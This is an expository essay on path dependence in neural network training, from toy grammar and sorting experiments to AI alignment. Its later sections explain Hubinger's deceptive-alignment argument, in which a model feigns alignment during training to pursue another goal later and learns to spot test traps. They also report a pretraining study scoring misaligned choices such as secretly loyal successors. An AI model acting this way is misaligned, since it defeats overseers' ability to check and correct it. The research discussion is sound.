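The test also linked trained models to versions of themselves trained further on children's stories or computer code. It linked the language model Llama 2 to a version trained on 500 billion more tokens, with a p-value of 0.002. The starting models had already learned a great deal, so the matches may come from that earlier training as well as from the seed.

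A very small p-value means that a trace is detectable, not that it is large. The correlations were weak, and Li, Tong and colleagues measured them on random strings that a user would rarely enter. Nothing in ordinary training penalizes such a trace, so its survival is consistent with both views. The evidence for the history view would be stronger if a difference between seeds changed answers to ordinary text and survived training intended to remove it.

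### An early strategy that gives way

Training can also replace a strategy that already gives correct answers. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input showed two labeled characters, followed by a third that the network had to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept the same label throughout training.

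A network can solve this task by finding the matching character in the input and copying its label, which is a form of in-context learning. It can also store the correct label for each class in its weights and use the input only to narrow the choice to two labels. Both strategies work on the training data. To tell them apart, the experimenters swapped the two labels in the input. A network that copies then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on stored labels still gives the original.

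Copying dominated early in training. Copying and recall of stored labels were both present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and recall gradually took over. The data and the objective stayed the same, so anyone who predicted the network's later behavior from an early test would have been wrong.

The change was mainly in the first layer, where attention heads switched from attending to the previous item to attending to their own position. The second layer stayed almost the same and became part of the new strategy. A one-layer network can also learn to use stored labels, but the two-layer networks relied heavily on both layers. A network may therefore keep parts of the early strategy's circuit after it stops using that strategy. The slow development of the new strategy also helped the early one appear.

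Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues made the early strategy, copying, last by changing the data. Normally, the matching character was a different drawing from the same class. When they used exactly the same drawing, training no longer favored the stored labels in the long run, and copying persisted. This result fits the objective view well.

### Choices that show in the answers and choices that don't

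If a clock network and a pizza network both add without error, they give the same answer on every possible input. The choice of algorithm therefore can't change an answer unless the network or the task changes, though it might affect how easily someone can compress or retrain the network.

Other solutions agree on the training data but differ on new inputs. The two kinds of sorting network give different answers on longer lists, and models that learn different algorithms for tracking shuffled objects can differ on longer sequences while they are still learning. For such networks, which solution lasts matters in practice.

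Researchers have studied this kind of divergence most closely in networks that turn statements into questions. A network can do this by moving either the main clause's auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary in the sentence. In "The dog will chase the cat that can swim", both rules move "will", so the question doesn't reveal which rule the network uses.

To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, the structural rule, which English follows, moves "will" to the front, while the first-auxiliary rule moves "can". In the experiments, every question in the training data fits both rules, but the test uses statements like this one, for which the rules give different questions. A network scores 100 percent on the test if it always follows the structural rule and 0 if it always follows the first-auxiliary rule.

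The task comes from a debate in linguistics about whether children need an inborn preference for structure to learn grammar. According to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), sentences that could teach the difference make up less than 0.1 percent of what adults say to children, but children consistently use the structural rule from the age of about four and a half. For neural networks, the same task shows whether learning one rule rather than the other changes behavior on new sentences, even when ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal which rule a network learned.

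### Longer training brings out the structural rule

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, showed that earlier studies had stopped training too soon when they concluded that transformers follow word order on this task. Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 updates on 100,000 examples, using ten seeds at each depth. The test checked the first word of the question, which is enough to tell the rules apart.

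Accuracy on ordinary held-out examples leveled off early. At that point, networks of the best depth averaged less than 40 percent accuracy on the sentences where the rules give different answers. By the end of training, they averaged just under 90 percent. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. It replaces one general rule with another, whereas ordinary grokking replaces memorized answers with a general rule.

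Networks of intermediate depth learned the structural rule on most seeds, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did. Some of the earlier studies had used one to three layers, and others had used twelve.

Murty and colleagues also compared each network's internal computation with one that combines words step by step along a tree. The trees that best matched a network's computation came closer to correct English grammar during training, even in networks that never learned the structural rule. So a network can represent grammatical structure and still form questions by word order. Networks with the best depth had the most tree-like computation. The size of the weights didn't identify the successful networks.

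The shift to the structural rule seems to favor the objective view, since the networks moved away from an early solution without any change in their training. But the questions alone didn't favor the structural rule. The training data also included statements to copy, some of which had a structure that the questions never showed. According to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) found that transformers learned the structural rule only when the training objective was to predict every word of the text, and that the two rules can coexist and compete inside a network.

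### The training data and the seed

Qin and colleagues traced the choice of rule to the copied statements. In "The dog that can swim will bark", a clause separates the subject from its verb, which linguists call center embedding. In "The dog will chase the cat that can swim", the clause comes at the end, which makes the sentence right-branching. A network can predict the verbs in right-branching sentences fairly well from nearby words. With center embedding, it has to connect a verb to a subject further back, so a rule based on structure becomes more useful.

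They trained six-layer transformers for 300,000 updates with 50 seeds per setting. The questions were the same each time, and only the statements to copy varied:

| Statements to copy | Result where the rules diverge |
|---|---|
| None | no seed learned the structural rule |
| All right-branching | no seed learned the structural rule |
| 99% right-branching, 1% center-embedded | networks consistently followed the first-auxiliary rule |
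| 10% right-branching, 90% center-embedded | stable runs split between the two rules |
| All center-embedded | strong preference for the structural rule |

All the networks formed questions correctly on ordinary held-out examples. Mixing 1 percent right-branching statements into a set of center-embedded ones made networks considerably less likely to learn the structural rule. When all the statements were right-branching, networks scored about 25 percent, close to chance, so they hadn't learned the first-auxiliary rule consistently either.

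Mixed data also made training unstable. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 updates and calculated the average change in accuracy,

(1/T) Σ |Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁|,

where Aₜ is the accuracy at test t and T is the number of tests. A run that stays at 0 or 100 percent has a value of zero, while one that alternates between 20 and 80 percent has a value of 60 points. When networks followed one rule consistently, their accuracy was stable. Others swung back and forth between the rules, even though their training loss and ordinary accuracy hardly moved.

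With the original training data, every run scored 0 percent when its training loss leveled off. Many runs then shifted toward the structural rule, often with large reversals along the way. The first solution may therefore disappear without a stable one replacing it.

The results also depended on the variety of the statements. Qin and colleagues used only center-embedded statements and counted the different grammatical structures among them. With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the structural rule only to sentences that resembled those they had seen. Between 5 and 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the structural rule.

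These results support both views about selection, under different conditions. When one kind of statement dominates and the data are varied enough, most seeds learn the same rule, as the objective view predicts. When the data are mixed, networks trained on the same data can learn different rules depending on the seed, and so behave differently on new sentences.

Zhao and colleagues trained their networks for twice as long, 600,000 updates, and some seeds still reached one rule and some the other. When only 10 percent of the statements were center-embedded, some networks scored 0 and others between 80 and 100 percent.

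We can't yet conclude that the first-auxiliary rule would persist if training favored another rule. Qin and colleagues found similar training losses across seeds, which suggests that the rules fit the objective about equally well late in training. Both groups also steadily lowered the learning rate, so late updates may have been too small to change the rule. The final scores don't show how long each network had been following its rule.

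An experimenter could add that pressure by taking networks that have settled on the first-auxiliary rule, restoring the learning rate, and training them on questions where only the structural rule is correct. The experimenter would also train new networks on the same questions for comparison. If the settled networks switched to the structural rule after about as many examples as the new networks needed to learn it, the current objective would have outweighed their earlier training. If they needed far more examples, or never switched, that would be evidence that the first-auxiliary rule persists under pressure.

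### Pretrained language models

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* describes transformers that were trained on Wikipedia or on speech addressed to children before they learned to form questions. This earlier training made them prefer the structural rule, and the child-directed speech did so with far less text than Wikipedia. The question examples fitted both rules, so none of them contradicted this preference. But the preference did affect how the models handled new sentences, so this is a clearer case of earlier training changing behavior than the traces that Li, Tong and colleagues found.

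Delayed learning of grammar also occurs during pretraining. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They separated the pairs whose critical phrase had appeared in the training text from those whose phrase had not. For five grammatical phenomena, the models generalized to the unseen phrases only after a delay. The delay alone doesn't show whether the models first followed a different rule or memorized phrases.

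Large models appear to have learned the structural rule. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 distinguished correct from incorrect questions of this kind with 100 percent accuracy in both English and Norwegian. However, the training text of such models probably includes many sentences where only the structural rule works, so GPT-4's success doesn't show which rule it would have learned from data that fit both.

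## What the experiments can say about values that depend on the training path

Two networks can form every training question correctly and still follow different grammatical rules, because the rules give different results only on sentences that training left out. A similar problem worries people who study AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Models with different values could behave identically in training and differently afterward. The order of training might then determine which values a model ends up with.

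*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Evan Hubinger, 2022) describes an agent trained on a video game in which a gold coin always lay at the right edge of the screen. The agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Both goals succeed as long as the coin stays there, so experimenters can tell which one the agent has only by moving the coin.

### Path dependence and what depends on it

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) describe what high and low path dependence would mean for AI safety. If path dependence is high, a small change to the training procedure can alter how the final model handles unfamiliar inputs. Circuits that develop early persist, and they can keep alternatives from developing because they already perform the task and leave little error signal. If path dependence is low, different training runs produce similar models, and a fixed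 property such as simplicity is enough to predict which model results. Hebbar and Hubinger don't take a side, and they expect the answer to vary with task and architecture.

Grokking is a possible reason for low path dependence, because an efficient set of circuits might displace clumsy early ones late in training. Hebbar and Hubinger wonder whether a very capable model will develop general reasoning circuits that handle more cases per parameter and so replace many of the earlier circuits. A safety property that depends on the old circuits would then look stable for most of training and vanish at the end.

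High and low path dependence each have advantages for safety. With high path dependence, developers can check a model's goals halfway through training, when it is simpler and easier to examine, and expect the result to hold for the finished model. Corrections at that stage are also more likely to last. A model that answers honestly while people can still verify its answers would probably stay honest when they no longer can.

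If path dependence is low, early checks are no longer useful, but developers who follow broadly the same recipe get models with broadly the same values, even if many details of their code differ. If it is high, they might have to copy a safe procedure exactly. Low path dependence would also make it easier to design training that favors a particular kind of algorithm, such as the smallest circuit that does the task, and some solutions to alignment may need such a preference. But consistency helps only if the common outcome is good, since every developer would share a bad outcome too.

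### Deceptive alignment under both assumptions

Hubinger applies the two extremes to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it is trying to look aligned, so that it can pursue another goal later. He assumes that training is demanding enough to require a full understanding of what the developers want. Three kinds of model would then perform equally well:

- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal as its own.
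- A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and plays along.

In Hubinger's high path-dependence scenario, the model starts with proxies, which are rough stand-ins for the intended goal, such as going right. Gradient descent improves both the proxies and the model's understanding of the world, because improving either one brings diminishing returns. Internal alignment would require the proxies to become perfect before the model understands that it is in training, which Hubinger considers unlikely. He thinks it more likely that the model's understanding of what the developers want will become more accurate than its proxies.

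Training can close this gap by replacing the proxies with a pointer to that knowledge, but there are many ways to get the pointer slightly wrong, and each lowers performance. Training can also turn a proxy into a long-term goal. If a model has the long-term goal of getting coins and understands training, it can serve that goal by doing whatever training rewards for now. Hubinger regards this as the shorter path. Such a model performs equally well whether its goal is coins or stamps, so gradient descent then barely changes the goal, apart from the effects of regularization.

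In the low path-dependence scenario, Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. There is essentially one way to have exactly the intended goal and a few ways to point to it, but almost any long-term goal will lead a model to act as if it had the intended one. The simplest such goal takes very little to specify, so a preference for simple models favors deception. A preference for fast models works against deception, since a deceptive model must reason from its own goal to the behavior that training rewards. Hubinger gives speed little weight because he expects models chosen for speed to generalize badly.

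He therefore expected deception by default in both scenarios, though he thought low path dependence slightly more likely. The remedies differ because, if the path matters, developers can inspect and correct a model while it has only proxy goals and isn't yet hiding anything.

The longest objection in the comments came from Robert Kirk, a PhD student at University College London. He doubted that making a goal long-term is a small change, because the model must first be able to plan that far ahead, and some proxies, such as wrapping up a task near its end, don't extend naturally beyond the task. He also doubted that a gap would open between the model's knowledge and its proxies. He argued that a model learns to represent what the developers want mainly because that representation is useful as a target, so its goals should improve along with its knowledge.

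Kirk objected to the simplicity argument because a deceptive model also has to represent the training objective, and an aligned model could simply refer to the same representation. He dropped this objection after talking with Hubinger. If the stored world model is very simple, perhaps little more than physics, the model works out what the developers want while it runs, so its weights contain no ready-made representation that a goal could refer to.

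In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton (posting as DavidW) reaches the opposite conclusion from Hubinger. He lists four properties that deceptive alignment requires, including goal-directed behavior, and argues that the order in which such properties develop strongly affects how likely deception is. Hubinger's high path-dependence scenario also depends on the order of development, so the two disagree partly about what a model learns first.

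### The toy results, property by property

Hebbar and Hubinger break path dependence down into eight properties. They suspect that these go together but list them separately in case they don't. Small networks provide some evidence on each:

| Property | Evidence for high path dependence | Evidence for low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across runs | The seed decides which algorithm a sorting network learns | All of Chughtai and colleagues' networks used one general algorithm |
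| Sensitivity to small changes in the setup | Raising one layer's initial scale from 0.010 to 0.013 made every sorting network two-stage | Addition networks kept one algorithm under every learning rule that grokked |
| Distinct clusters | Without their second attention layer, sorting networks fail almost completely or not at all | Networks that make change form more of a continuum |
| Stability of clusters | Some grammar networks settle on one rule | Others swing back and forth between two |
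| Prediction from mid-training | The algorithm for tracking objects is recognizable after 7 percent of a run | Networks that copy labels early later recall them from their weights |
| Effect of early intervention | An intermediate task steers how models track objects | Starting with shorter sequences left the usual split between algorithms |
| Survival of circuits | Frequencies that start out strong usually survive | Weight decay removes memorized answers |
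| No simple rule that predicts the solution | Networks often learn a less efficient representation of permutations | Margin maximization predicts units with a single frequency |

Variance across runs, sensitivity to the setup and early intervention have the best support, although the clearest cases come from sorting and object tracking. Even variance across runs is nearly untested for the clock and the pizza. The stability of clusters is the least tested property. A stable solution should recover from a small push and switch permanently only after a large one, but none of these experiments pushed a finished sorting network toward the other algorithm to see whether it returned.

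The framework also reduces to two practical questions: how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and how well another run predicts it. Hebbar and Hubinger ask whether a setup that allows one kind of prediction rules out the other. In object tracking without steering, an early check predicts the outcome better than another run does. In the labeling task, an early check is misleading, although the data favor recall in the long run. Hubinger allows for setups in which both predictions work. In the grammar networks trained on mixed data, different seeds reach different rules and a single run can switch several times, which suggests that both predictions can also fail.

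Hubinger cites grokking as evidence for low path dependence, arguing that the network eventually arrives at exactly the right algorithm, whatever it did before. Modular addition gives little support for this, because networks with perfect accuracy give the same answers whichever algorithm their training path led them to. The network also keeps part of its early structure through grokking, including the general mechanism that grows before test accuracy rises and usually the frequencies that start out strong. The shift from one grammatical rule to another is closer to the replacement that Hebbar and Hubinger have in mind.

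Neel Nanda commented on Hebbar and Hubinger's post with other evidence for low path dependence, which is that language models across a range of sizes form induction heads at around the same point in training. He suggested studying five runs each of two sizes of GPT-2, with 600 saved checkpoints, to see whether abilities that differ halfway through training converge by the end. Kirk replied to the post that low path dependence is hard to establish because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs.

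Another commenter described a small experiment in which a two-layer network trained for about 100 steps with a penalty that favors weights of zero, and then without it. The network learned a decision boundary that it doesn't learn without the penalty, and kept it for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed. A skeptic answered that this isn't path dependence if random starts practically always lead to the same solution. The skeptic meant variation between seeds, which matters when developers might get different results by accident. The commenter meant sensitivity to early nudges, which matters when developers want to steer the result. A nudge might reliably produce an outcome that will never turn up across seeds because its chance is one in 10¹⁵.

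### What corresponds to a value

The closest counterpart to a value in these experiments is an algorithm, but only some pairs of algorithms make a good comparison. The clock and pizza algorithms don't, because they give the same answers, and values matter through the choices they lead to. The sorting solutions give the same outputs in training and different ones later, just as the goals of going right and getting the coin lead to the same behavior in training and different behavior later. But a single-stage sorting network that fails on long lists lacks an ability, whereas a model with the wrong values could remain competent and use its abilities for something else. A network that follows the first-auxiliary rule is a better match, because it forms questions consistently but by a different rule from the one English speakers use.

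The frequency in an addition network resembles the goal of Hubinger's deceptive model in that nothing in training favors replacing either one. The toy networks therefore support the idea that an arbitrary early feature can last if training doesn't select against it. They provide no evidence about how a model would acquire a deceptive goal, because an addition network has no representation of its own training.

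Researchers also know what to look for in a toy network, because they can write down both rules for forming questions and construct sentences on which the rules give different results. But nobody has a complete list of the values a large model might acquire, and a model that understands training could recognize the test. Hubinger expects traps, situations in which a model wrongly believes it can safely misbehave, to expose early deceptive models but to stop working as models get better at spotting the traps.

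Language models are also trained differently from the addition networks, which typically see the same examples hundreds or thousands of times under one objective. A language model sees most of its text only once or a few times, then goes through further stages with new data and new objectives. A late transition that would replace an early solution may not have time to happen, which Hebbar and Hubinger count as high path dependence. But each new stage can also add training pressure that a small network isn't under. The object-tracking experiments come closest to this kind of training because they include an intermediate task before the final one.

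Even those experiments keep the data fixed within each stage. In reinforcement learning, a model's own behavior affects the data it learns from next, and one commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected this feedback to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety. Small networks also don't gain new kinds of action as they train. Hebbar and Hubinger ask how a goal learned from running a factory would carry over once the system could hack computers to get more computing power, and modular addition involves no comparable change.

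### Values instilled in pretraining

A more direct test would give language models different values early on, train them identically afterward and see whether the differences remain. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They cite a finding by Ji and colleagues that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining.

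The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text, and varied only the material about AI systems. One model got the ordinary text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The systems chose the aligned option in one model's documents and the misaligned option in the other's.

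The test had 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, a model designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the other 1,503 tested whether the effect carried over. Before any further training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

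| Pretraining text | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned examples chose the misaligned action in 9 percent of the covered scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the model trained with ordinary text. The effect of a difference in earlier training therefore lasted through identical later training, as it did in the object-tracking experiments.

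The misaligned examples had a less lasting effect. The model trained on them did worst before post-training but better than the model trained on ordinary text afterward, so an evaluation before post-training would not have predicted how these two models finally ranked. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

Post-training also put little pressure on the choices in the test. Its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test scenarios were about deception and power-seeking. The aligned tendency may have lasted because nothing in post-training opposed it. Tice and colleagues also found that aligned examples in pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly unsafe data makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

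The experiment gives little support to the idea that a model must learn good values early. In further models, Tice and colleagues added the aligned documents only in about the last tenth of base training, or only in the last hundredth, using a tenth as much synthetic text. Before post-training, later insertion had the larger effect. After post-training, misalignment rates were 13.2 percent with documents throughout and 15.2 percent with documents only at the very end. No model received the documents only early in training, so the experiment doesn't show how long their effect lasts through ordinary pretraining.

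Each condition had only one run, because a run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. The error bars show variation across eight versions of the question format, not across seeds, so chance could explain a difference as small as 45 versus 51 percent. Chance is less likely to explain the drop to 9 percent, because aligned documents also lowered the rate when they came late in training.

A model's choice between two written options shows what it predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the model itself would do with real tools. A deceptively aligned model would also pick the aligned option, so a low misalignment score can't rule out deception. Tice and colleagues suggest that starting post-training with better values could make a model less likely to acquire a wrong goal early and then hide it, but they haven't tested this.
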